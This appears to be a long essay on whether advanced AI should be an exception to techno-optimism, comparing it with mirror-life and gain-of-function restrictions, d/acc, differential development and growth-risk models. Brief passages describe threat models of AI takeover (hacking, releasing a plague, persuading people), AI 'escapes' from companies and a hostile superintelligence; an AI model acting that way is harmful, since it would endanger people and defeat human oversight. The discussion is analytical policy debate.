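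In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a paper in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists asked the world not to build mirror bacteria at all. They reason from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. Bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them, recognising them largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked inside a person, a cow or a wheat plant. The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it, and it would not necessarily starve, because many bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness.

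Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They considered a safeguard that makes the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error could defeat it, and anyone who had the bacteria could remove it fairly easily. They also doubt that people could spread mirror antibiotics or resistant crops through the world's ecosystems fast enough to matter.

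Adamala and colleagues argue that nobody should do research that aims to create a mirror organism, and that funders should say they will not pay for it. They also want governments and funders to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and to consider monitoring purchases of some of the building blocks. They want no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicines, and they want most research on synthetic cells to continue. The narrow exception for AI has the same form, since it would forbid one goal and the last steps towards it but leave the surrounding field free.

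It would be hard to call these scientists enemies of biotechnology, since they include the geneticist George Church; Craig Venter, who led a private effort to sequence the human genome; and Kevin Esvelt, who helped invent modern gene drives. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most were at first sceptical of the danger. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Their argument concerns cells and immune systems, so nobody can dismiss it as a by-product of the dispute over AI.

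However, one step in the argument applies poorly to AI. Adamala and colleagues also say that mirror bacteria would bring few benefits, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. Society would therefore lose little by giving up the bacteria. Almost nobody thinks the same of advanced AI, least of all advocates who expect it to be capable of curing diseases. To use mirror life as a precedent, these advocates have to show that narrower AI systems could supply most of the benefits, or that no benefit could justify the risk.

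Scientists do not all agree even about mirror life. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop of 125 scientists, biosafety officers, ethicists and others, some attracted by its uses in manufacturing or medicine and others convinced that nobody should create it. Ireland explains why it is hard to decide where research should stop. Mirror proteins may make longer-lasting drugs, and biologists have good reasons to try to build ordinary cells from scratch, but progress in both fields would bring a mirror cell closer. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that such progress could enable a wider range of people to attempt one. Restraint by scientists may also not be enough. In Think Global Health, supporters of a ban called for it to become lasting policy, arguing that once the technology existed, it would be hard to stop a determined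 person from using it.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research came under scrutiny much earlier. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that bird flu researchers then voluntarily halted their work until early 2013 while others debated it. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the scientists advising on whether journals should print the results initially recommended leaving out some details. The argument became more bitter after Covid-19, when some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory.

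The American government has now made an exception of its own, for some biological research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, giving it new hosts, helping it resist treatment, and recreating one that has died out. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Borderline projects go to an independent board, and researchers who fail to report a dangerous result may lose federal money for up to five years. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director describes this as the first explicit American prohibition. The policy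 does not yet ban privately funded work.

Many microbiologists think the government has set the limits on pathogen research in the wrong place. They make pathogens more dangerous partly to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, so a ban could leave people less prepared for a natural pandemic. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks officials meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long asked for stricter controls, says the result could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

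The suspension of tuberculosis research illustrates their complaint and shows how officials can apply an exception far too widely even when the principle behind it is sound. President Trump ordered agencies in 2025 to suspend risky pathogen research, and they stopped 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports. A rule limited to threats to humanity as a whole would have left most of that work alone.

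The policy is more permissive about designing new biological agents in software, which it forbids only when the work involves a foreign country or organisation on a government list. The restrictions return when somebody applies for federal money to make the design in a laboratory. This makes sense if the danger comes from agents escaping from a laboratory, but less sense if the design is itself dangerous, because a stranger with a laboratory could follow it.

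Like Coefficient Giving, BlueDot Impact, best known for its courses on AI safety, also applies its concern to biology. It published the strategy by Scharfman and Strahle, who want to delay biological attacks, detect them early and help people withstand them, so most of their programme is building things. The LessWrong post *Biological risk from the mirror world* endorses the warning about mirror bacteria and calls the danger distant and avoidable. Yudkowsky and Soares, when they answer the charge that they are against technology, name only AI as something they would stop, though Yudkowsky has elsewhere criticised governments for failing to ban gain-of-function research.

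These examples are better evidence of consistency than support for nuclear power is, because the advocates accept a second restriction that follows from the same rule. But they are little evidence of what a typical supporter of an AI pause thinks of virology.

Consistency can also count against people who want strict rules for biology and none for AI. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, a satire, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retold recent incidents at AI companies as virus leaks from laboratories. One laboratory's virus infects a competitor, another reaches Europe, and a later one gets into the government of Australia. An imaginary member of the public keeps asking why nobody outside the laboratories is in charge. Rasmussen points out that virologists work under institutional, national and sometimes international rules, while AI companies largely regulate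 themselves. She is not an ally of the advocates, since she also mocks the "scenarios" that biosecurity experts write as fiction without evidence. But her comparison is fair, and anyone who thinks leaks justify outside control of virology but not of AI has to explain why.

### How far the exception could spread

A rule that covers AI, nuclear weapons and some biology might expand to cover much more. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He knows of none today, but he expects people to find some eventually if science continues under present institutions. Nobody can say in advance which research will lead to one. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". If von Neumann was right,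 a narrow exception will either be too narrow to protect anyone or grow into a general fear of science.

Nielsen himself was drawn to that conclusion and came to regard all his technical projects with unease, but he stops short of it. He thinks people have coped surprisingly well with the problems that technology creates, and without superintelligence he would probably leave the rest to future generations. Superintelligence alarms him because it might produce dangerous discoveries faster than people can respond, even if it obeys its owners perfectly. On this view, AI is exceptional because it speeds up everything else on the list. That gives advocates a reason to treat it differently from an ordinary laboratory, but critics can use the same reason against them, since a superintelligence might speed up the defences too.

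### Whether "technology" predicts anything

Accelerationists often reply that people have always said this time is different. Technology has usually turned out well, as optimists expected, and accelerationists infer that AI probably will too. This is an argument from a reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one.

Holly Elmore (2023), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, rejects technology as a reference class in *The "technology" bucket error*. She borrows the phrase "bucket error" from an essay about a girl who cannot admit to a spelling mistake because she thinks writers never make them. The girl has put two separate things, spelling correctly and being a writer, in one mental bucket, and Elmore thinks people make the same mistake with technology. Ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses are all technology, but they have little in common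 except that they tend to increase what people can do. Knowing that something is technology is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will be good. AI is technology, but one could as accurately call it a weapon or, once it matches human intelligence, an "alien mind", and each label would suggest a different forecast.

She adds that enthusiasts leave chemical and nuclear weapons out of technology's record, though these are technologies too, and asks whether bans on them have held the world back. She also responds to people who say the world has never ended before. If it had, nobody would be here to record it, so survivors would find a clean record no matter how dangerous the past had been.

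In the comments under her essay, Matthew Barnett agreed with most of this but defended the general rule. He compared it with the rule that lying is bad. Some lies are justified, but the rule is usually true, and he uses it as a reminder to look for strong evidence before making an exception. He also thinks many people are biased against new things, which is a reason to require even stronger evidence. When Elmore asked why AI was not already an exception, he said he had seen no good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe by default.

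Julian Hazell objected that even if AI had a 90% chance of leading to a wonderful future, a 10% chance of catastrophe would be far too high, because the stakes are high and people could not easily change course. Barnett agreed that the risk was much too high and supported careful regulation. He only denied that AI was an exception to the rule that technology is good, since in the most likely case it might be the best technology ever.

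Barnett and Hazell disagreed less than they seemed to, because Barnett was defending a forecast and Hazell was talking about policy. An advocate of the narrow exception can accept Barnett's rule as a forecast and still want to limit frontier AI, as Berger and Oehlsen do. Yudkowsky and Soares can't accept the forecast, because they think disaster is very likely. They need evidence strong enough to overturn it, while Hazell needs only enough to make a 10% risk credible.

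Matthew Yglesias (2026) also narrows the rule in *Technological progress isn’t always good*. He thinks that optimists are right in the vast majority of the disputes they have in mind, but that those disputes come from the past 250 years and took place within particular political communities. Ships that could cross the Atlantic were a disaster for the Inca, whose society did not survive to see the long-run benefits. Farming fed more people but also let farming societies kill or enslave their neighbours, and Yglesias judges the results overwhelmingly worse than hunter-gatherer life. In an earlier column, *The Techno-Optimist’s Fallacy*, he accepted that technology has done people enormous good on the whole but denied that every technology must therefore be good.

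His Inca example suggests that the dispute is about whether superintelligence would be a tool or something more like the arrival of a stronger society. The modern record comes mostly from tools that remained under the control of the societies that adopted them. If superintelligence would be another such tool, that record is relevant and Barnett's rule deserves a lot of weight. If it would be more like a stronger society, the modern record is weak evidence and the Inca are a better guide. Neither side can settle this by choosing a category, since calling AI an "alien mind" assumes the danger that Elmore wants to establish, and calling it "technology" can introduce without argument the safety that her opponents assume.

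Defenders of the default therefore need to show that AI shares whatever made earlier technologies turn out well, such as the chance to correct mistakes. They should also say what evidence would change their minds, since a default that no evidence could override would be dogma. People who want to make AI an exception need to explain how it would cause a catastrophe and why the usual corrections would fail. They also have to avoid searching through categories to put AI in until they find a frightening one.

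A stricter defender can object that nobody has any such evidence. Superintelligence does not exist, so nobody has observed how it behaves or knows which narrower category it belongs to. On this view, the only sound method is to use the broadest category available, because it contains the most examples. But a large sample helps only if it resembles the thing in question. For example, ten thousand records of house cats would give a precise estimate of how dangerous house cats are, but that estimate would be badly wrong for a tiger.

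The objection would also apply to mirror bacteria, which do not exist either. Adamala and colleagues had no record of mirror epidemics, so they used evidence about separate parts of the risk: experiments on mirror proteins, knowledge of how infections start, and a history of accidents in secure laboratories. Anyone persuaded by their case has already accepted that a technology can be an exception to the default before it exists. Nielsen gives an older example. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives". But he knew only conventional bombs, which were poor evidence about an atomic one. The physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt detailed claims about which materials could sustain a chain reaction and why it would explode.

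Nielsen admits that warnings about superintelligence rarely have that kind of detail, and he thinks this is partly unavoidable. If people can already describe a route to extinction step by step, finding it didn't require a superintelligence. A convincing warning might also lead people to prevent the disaster, and anyone who worked out a detailed plan would hesitate to publish it. These are good explanations of why the evidence is thin, but they don't strengthen it, and Nielsen agrees that asking for a detailed argument is reasonable.

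The scientists who warned about mirror life published a long technical report on its feasibility and dangers, and invited other experts to find errors in it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a book-length argument about what very capable systems would do. They can also point to failures of existing AI, including the escapes that Rasmussen satirises, but those did little harm, and companies could study them afterwards. Someone who accepts the rule and agrees that it covers mirror bacteria can still find the evidence about superintelligence too weak to include it as well.

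## Speeding up some technologies and slowing others

Even if frontier AI meets every test for an exception, people may not be able to slow it down while speeding up almost everything else. Differential technological development is the theory that people can speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones. Its supporters want to do both so that the protection arrives first.

### Why the order matters

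The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about the ways humanity could go extinct. He started from the premise that if a technology is feasible and would make a lot of money, probably nobody can prevent it. There are too many independent countries, and too little surveillance, to enforce a ban completely. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal. People can still affect how quickly each technology develops, and sometimes which one comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

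Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040 and the defence against it in 2050, and each year in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those ten years is almost 10%. If people delay the dangerous technology by five years and bring the defence forward by five, both arrive in 2045 and the risk disappears. If they delay both by ten years, they lose ten years of benefits without reducing the risk, because the gap is still ten years. So the theory doesn't support slowing technology in general. It could even favour speeding everything up if that shortened the gap. Economists have examined this possibility in models of growth and risk.

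The example assumes that the defence doesn't depend on the danger, but with AI it often does. Berger and Oehlsen point out that researchers can now study safety questions by experiment because AI systems have become more capable. It is hard to develop a safety technique before there is anything to test it on. Someone who accepts this might want AI companies to pause at each stage until the techniques catch up, rather than stop now and wait for a complete solution.

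Whether a technology protects anyone can also depend on the order in which technologies are developed. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which he says could have quite different effects before and after many countries deploy long-range missiles. When Ronald Reagan proposed a shield for the United States, the missiles were already in place. Nielsen recalls that many analysts thought it would make war more likely, because a country safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

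In 2019 Bostrom revised his definition to put more weight on existential risk. In 2022 Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues widened the range of technologies worth speeding up. Safety technologies make a risky technology less likely to go wrong, defensive technologies protect people when it does, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger. For AI, a substitute might be a system that designs drugs but has no general abilities.

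People still disagree about which technologies belong on which list. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence, because it might help people build defences against self-copying robots before the robots became common. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it today, and wonders whether the change only reflects what people happen to be worrying about. He now thinks it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence for its defence. He has also heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, "obviously" defensive, and others call them "obviously" offensive. The interfaces might help humans keep up with AI or help a government control its citizens. He recommends that several independent groups regularly assess each technology.

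This weakness in the theory matters less for some technologies than others. Hardly anyone thinks that better aircraft safety or flame-retardant building materials make the world more dangerous.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin brought the idea to many people who had never read Bostrom. He co-founded Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) calls the second-most-valuable blockchain (a shared record that no single company controls). In November 2023, a month after Andreessen published his manifesto, Buterin responded with a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023).

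He agrees with Andreessen about much. He notes that even the world wars look small on a chart of life expectancy next to a century of improvement in food, sanitation and medicine, and he thinks American drug regulators are far too slow. He is uneasy about slowing even one sector, because the others depend on it. But he doesn't think the pursuit of profit will lead technology in the right direction by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after people spent decades worrying about the climate and paying for research.

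Buterin calls his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland can leave most decisions to its cantons and referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. He wants technology to make defence easier for everyone, and sorts the technologies that could do this into four fields.

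| Field | Main threats | Examples of what Buterin wants |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of essentials, settlements on other planets |
| Biological defence | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber defence | Hacking and theft | Secure chips and operating systems, cryptography that protects privacy |
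| Information defence | Scams and misinformation | Prediction markets, notes on social media posts that users of different politics approve |

Most of these would be worth having even if nobody had ever worried about AI. They also don't need a central authority to decide who the good people are, which matters to Buterin because he distrusts plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme power.

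He treats AI separately because he considers it a new kind of mind. He compares its arrival to humans overtaking monkeys, or to the origin of life, rather than to the invention of the telephone. He thinks a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave some places intact, but a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. Even a friendly one doesn't satisfy him, since it would probably keep humans as something like pets. He also thinks AI could help a few people control a country permanently, because an army of robots would never refuse to fire on a crowd.

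Buterin rejects the two usual answers. One is a single international project to build superintelligence, which he fears would become a world government. In nine small polls he ran, a majority always preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that his followers are not typical, since many of them want alternatives to state-run money. The other answer, popular with accelerationists, is many competing AIs. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last, because of his experience with Ethereum. Its developers reduced the share of the network running its most popular software from over 70% to under 45%, but only by a deliberate effort, and he expects superintelligences to be harder to balance. He would rather build AI tools that people direct closely, and eventually join human minds to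 machines.

The essay appealed to both sides. Buterin thanked Nate Soares and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, for comments on it, though commenting on a draft does not imply endorsement. When 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, interviewed Buterin in 2024, it said both camps had found the essay basically reasonable. Berger and Oehlsen quote the essay with approval. In November 2024, Buterin joined the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado for *d/acc closing panel* (2024), which ended a day of talks about d/acc.

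Buterin's proposal appeals to software developers partly because it gives them something to do. In his view, safety advocates mostly tell them to stop, while accelerationists tell them they are already heroes.

But the agreement was partly superficial. Buterin later complained that some people had adopted the name d/acc while openly working on offence. Nielsen admired Buterin's essay but thought it didn't explain how anyone would pay for defence. The makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and makers of air filters that stop an epidemic have the same problem. He also saw no answer to the "recipes for ruin" he fears science will uncover. If there is no defence against such a recipe, the only protection is for nobody to know it.

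Safety advocates raised the objection that Buterin found most compelling. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, most defences will come too late, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology. Buterin had proposed speeding up the defences but not delaying the danger. The past successes he cites don't help much here, because people lived with smog for generations before they cleaned the air, and he says they might not get a second attempt with superintelligence.

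In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin accepted the point and proposed two ways to slow AI. The first is to make an AI's users, the companies that offer it and the developers who train it legally liable for the harm it does. He would consider extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give hospitals, laboratories and power companies a strong reason to secure their computers.

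If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. He calls both measures temporary, because laptops will probably match a supercomputer's capabilities five years later. They are meant to allow time to build the defences he wants.

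### Shared knowledge and shared inputs

Buterin's unease about slowing one sector points to a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI and speed up other technologies. If the sectors depend on one another, speeding up the others may speed up AI too.

In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen says that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", developing an argument he set out in *ASI existential risk* (2025). Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and he can't see how people could have had the benefits without the weapons.

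His more recent example is Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its makers left out the viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so the model is very bad at generating human viruses. But they released it openly, and Nielsen is nearly certain that anyone could undo the precaution with some further training. Gene therapists have an excellent reason to do so. They use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, so they need to know how to make viruses that infect humans and escape the immune system, which someone planning a pandemic would also want to know.

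If Nielsen is right, better science is one of the riskier things that safety advocates support, though it sounds like one of the safest. However, his argument shows that good and bad uses depend on the same knowledge, and they may still need different materials. He mentions that at least two people have worked out plausible designs for a homemade nuclear bomb. People can't build one because fissile material is scarce and the nuclear powers have kept fairly good control of it. Every university library has books on quantum mechanics, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

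Limiting access to the most advanced chips might help control AI, much as limiting access to fissile material helps control nuclear weapons. One Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing these chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry have told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous and surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks catching up might take well over a decade. A limit on chips could slow frontier AI without shutting down physics research. However, it would also affect scientists who use the same chips for other work, and it would become less effective over time if Buterin is right about laptops.

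Electricity is harder to separate from AI. In July 2025 Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, about as much as 50 large nuclear reactors produce, and asked the government for faster permits for power plants and transmission lines. That October OpenAI urged the United States to build 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, roughly twice what the country had added in 2024. The abundance agenda includes many of the same reforms. Balsa Research wants to rewrite the National Environmental Policy Act, and Berger and Oehlsen complain that the act now delays even clean energy.

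Much of the extra power might go to AI. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency expected data centers to account for almost half the growth in American electricity demand by 2030. Someone who campaigns for faster permits to get cheap, clean power is therefore also campaigning for something AI companies badly want. This connection is behind the local fights over data centers in 2026.

Skilled immigration is linked to AI even more directly, because one safety funder supports it partly for the sake of AI. Berger and Oehlsen say they fund research and advocacy on it so that the United States and other productive democracies can get "the best AI talent in the world". In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Removing that fee would help hospitals and universities, but also the companies that train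 frontier AI. Some of the immigrants would work on safety, but there is no reason to expect that most would.

Even building more housing has some effect on AI progress. Berger and Oehlsen support it partly because cheaper homes let people move to cities where they will innovate faster, and several leading AI companies are in San Francisco. But these companies already pay their researchers enough to afford homes there, so the effect must be very small.

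### How much the overlap matters

One reply to the worry that Coefficient Giving's growth programme speeds up AI is that AI companies already have so much money that a little more help makes hardly any difference. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they planned at least $490 billion of capital spending between them that year, much of it on AI data centers. Coefficient Giving's growth fund averages about $40 million a year, less than a twelve-thousandth as much. Berger and Oehlsen describe their organisation as very small beside the rest of the field to explain why they concentrate on safety, but the same point applies to their growth programme.

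This is convincing about research grants but much less so about permits. AI companies ask governments for faster permits because money can't buy them. Removing a legal obstacle makes more difference when more money is available to build. Small grants can also have large effects, which is why funders support campaigns. Berger was willing to pay for housing advocacy if it produced a home for about every $200 spent. A funder who expects that return from housing advocacy can't consistently assume that a campaign for faster power construction will achieve too little to matter.

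The objection is also weaker if superintelligence is close. New reactors usually take many years to build, so reforms to nuclear licensing will then do little to speed it up. Gas turbines and transmission lines already under construction are a bigger concern. An advocate who expects superintelligence within five years therefore has less reason to worry about supporting nuclear power than one who expects it in twenty.

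Shared inputs also help defensive technologies. Buterin notes in *d/acc* that solar panels and batteries make an economy richer and harder to disable, and that cheap medical scanners could help both the sick and people who want to connect brains to computers. Reformers therefore need to consider whether a reform increases the danger more than it strengthens defences, not just whether it helps AI. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of this for electricity.

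Another reply is that a funder can offset the added risk. Berger and Oehlsen describe how Coefficient Giving does this in metascience, the study of how to fund and conduct science better. Better-run science should produce more medicines, but better-run biology might also make engineered pandemics more likely. They therefore devote about 20% of the metascience portfolio to work that should improve biosecurity, even if that isn't its main purpose. They believe this is enough for the portfolio as a whole to reduce biological risk.

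Berger and Oehlsen's portfolio spends 80% of its money on ordinary metascience and 20% on biosecurity-minded work, so it reduces risk overall only if each dollar of the biosecurity-minded work removes more than four times as much risk as each dollar of ordinary metascience adds. That is quite plausible, since most metascience has nothing to do with pathogens and some of the offsetting work could deal with them directly. But Berger and Oehlsen don't estimate either amount, and their biosecurity team thinks that published forecasts badly underestimate biological risk in the coming decades. If each dollar of ordinary metascience adds more risk than they suppose, 20% may be too little.

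They describe no such rule for AI. Coefficient Giving spent about nine times as much on AI safety in 2025 as its growth fund spends in an average year. This would outweigh the fund's effect on AI if a dollar of safety work removed more than about a ninth of the risk that a dollar of growth work added. But Coefficient Giving would presumably spend the safety money anyway, and an offset should be something extra that a funder does because of the harm, as the 20% seems to be.

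The larger difficulty is finding work that reliably makes AI less dangerous. An air filter doesn't help anyone make a virus, but AI safety research often helps companies sell AI. Nielsen gives the example of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes them less likely to say appalling things but also more likely to do what customers want, and so more profitable. He believes that nearly all of the frontier companies' work on making AI controllable serves their business in this way, and that much of it speeds up AI. Someone who fears losing control of AI might accept the speedup in exchange for more control, but Nielsen doesn't, because he fears even an obedient superintelligence.

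Buterin suggests asking how an AI would take over. It might hack computers, release a plague or persuade people to trust it, and his list includes defences against each, such as air filters, that do little to help anyone train a more powerful model. These defences would reasonably offset the risk that criminals or terrorists misuse AI, but they would have to be enormous to protect people from everything a superintelligence might discover. For comparison, Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, and fire, unlike a superintelligence, can't invent new ways to cause harm.

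The better offset for the risk from superintelligence itself might be to fund ways to slow it down. A campaigner for cheap electricity could also campaign for the chips Buterin proposed, which would need weekly signatures to keep running. If governments could switch off most of the world's AI computing in an emergency, it would matter less that cheap power had allowed companies to build more of it. But a legislature can speed up permits by itself, while Buterin's scheme would need the agreement of several international bodies and the countries that make the chips. The extra power would probably arrive before the off switch, which is the order that differential technological development is meant to prevent.

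## Economic growth weighed against the risk of catastrophe

Faster growth can bring dangerous technologies sooner, as well as cures and higher incomes. An advocate who wants faster growth in everything except AI therefore has to ask whether that growth raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, and how much risk it is worth. People in progress studies and people who work on existential risk debated these questions in 2021, and economists have modeled them.

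### The car and the steering wheel

In 2021 Jason Crawford asked effective altruists to picture all of humanity in a car. He thought that people who worry about existential risk and people in progress studies both wanted the trip, and that both would like to go faster if they could be sure of not crashing. Those worried about existential risk think the car is out of control and want a better grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates. Those in progress studies think the car is already slowing down, and they mainly want to speed it up again, with steering secondary.

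Crawford wondered whether there was anything the other side would not give up for a small reduction in existential risk. He thought that if faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, failing to speed up would itself be almost a global catastrophe. But he accepted that a short moratorium on one line of research could make sense, as it had in genetic engineering. He also worried that some people were calling for progress to be slowed or reversed, and that a few were trying to wreck it.

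Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a summary of how effective altruism and progress studies differ. Both movements think the Industrial Revolution did people enormous good and that its importance is easy to overlook. People in progress studies fear that this kind of progress is running out. Effective altruists would also count the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb among history's most important events, because they first gave humanity the means to destroy itself. They also tend to expect AI to speed up progress whatever anyone does, so they see less need to push for it. Daniel thought the movements were probably closer to each other than either was to any other popular worldview. Patrick Collison, speaking for progress studies, described the difference as one of degree, saying he worried four or five times as much about too little progress as about too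 much.

Some of the disagreement depends on how long civilisation will last. The economist Tyler Cowen, who launched progress studies with Collison, has guessed, half jokingly, that it has 700 or 800 years left. Growth of 3% a year instead of 2% would make people more than a hundred times richer after 500 years. But if civilisation lasts a billion years, growth has to stop long before the end, and faster growth now would only bring it to its limits sooner. Even 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply the economy by about 10⁸⁶, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Crawford hopes civilisation will last millions or billions of years, but he gives more weight to people who are alive than to people who may never exist.

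In 2024 Crawford took up the argument again with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* Collier called many effective altruists "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists". She said that they worry mostly about advanced AI models and gene synthesis, and that reducing those risks takes more technology, such as better computer security and protective equipment. Crawford warned that in practice they could still become "neo-Luddites". He agrees that people can and should steer technology, but hears far more praise for the idea than analysis of what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he thinks, the praise turns into general calls to slow down or stop.

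Crawford wants companies to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards, but he opposes licences for chips or training runs, and any new agency that would have to approve AI systems. Collier conceded part of his warning. She thinks Americans overregulated nuclear power partly because of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons, and could easily see AI campaigners causing a similar mistake.

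Crawford and Collier also disagreed about whether to use numbers at all. Crawford said people in progress studies often refuse to give probabilities when too much is unknown. Collier replied that refusing to give them for AI amounts to saying that nobody can predict anything about it, even a few years ahead. She finds that building a model improves her thinking even when she throws away the answer. That is a sensible way to treat models of growth and extinction, because most of their inputs are guesses and building the models shows which guesses most affect the result.

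### How much risk a faster future is worth

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by developing slowly. If people could eventually settle the thousands of galaxies around our own, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even on his most conservative assumptions. Bostrom still concludes that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can bring the future forward only by years or decades, so whether that future happens at all matters far more than when it starts. He calculates that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

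The arithmetic is easier to follow with a shorter future. Suppose humanity has a million good years ahead, all equally valuable, and faster progress makes them start ten years sooner without changing when they end. People gain ten good years, or one part in 100,000. Let r be the added risk of losing the whole future. Speeding up breaks even when

(1 − r) × 1,000,010 = 1,000,000

which makes r about 0.001%. If haste adds more risk than that, it does more harm than good.

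The answer is very different if only people now alive count. Suppose new technology would improve the rest of their lives by 20%, through better health and higher incomes. Speeding up then breaks even when

(1 − r) × 1.2 = 1

so r is 1 − 1/1.2, or 16.7%. These are the odds of Russian roulette, and more than 16,000 times the risk that the million-year calculation allows.

Bostrom discusses a similar view, on which extinction is bad only for the people it kills or harms. Each living person would lose about 40 years of life on average, which he considers a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. On this view, safety would be very important but would not override everything else. Extinction would be a greater loss if some people now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space. But they might also die of old age before then, so they have a reason to want fast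 progress as well as safety.

Neither calculation by itself justifies making an exception only for AI. A 0.001% limit on the acceptable risk of catastrophe would rule out rushing AI, but also a good deal of biology research and perhaps some physics. A 16.7% limit would allow AI with the 10% risk that Julian Hazell called far too high. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject superintelligence under either limit. For people who think the risk is a few per cent, the answer depends on how much weight they give future generations.

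### Jones's dilemma

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asks when people should stop using an AI that makes them rich but might kill them. He supposes that it raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and that each year of use carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He says he made up the risk. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

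δ × v < g

Here δ is the chance of extinction from that year's use, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and g is the growth the AI provides. Jones sets v at 6 for the United States, where people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. At first the risk is 1%, so δ × v is 6%, less than the 10% growth, and people should go ahead. If the risk were 2%, δ × v would be 12%, and they should stop immediately.

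As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and gain less from buying more. They should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If γ is 2, no amount of consumption can raise welfare above a certain limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

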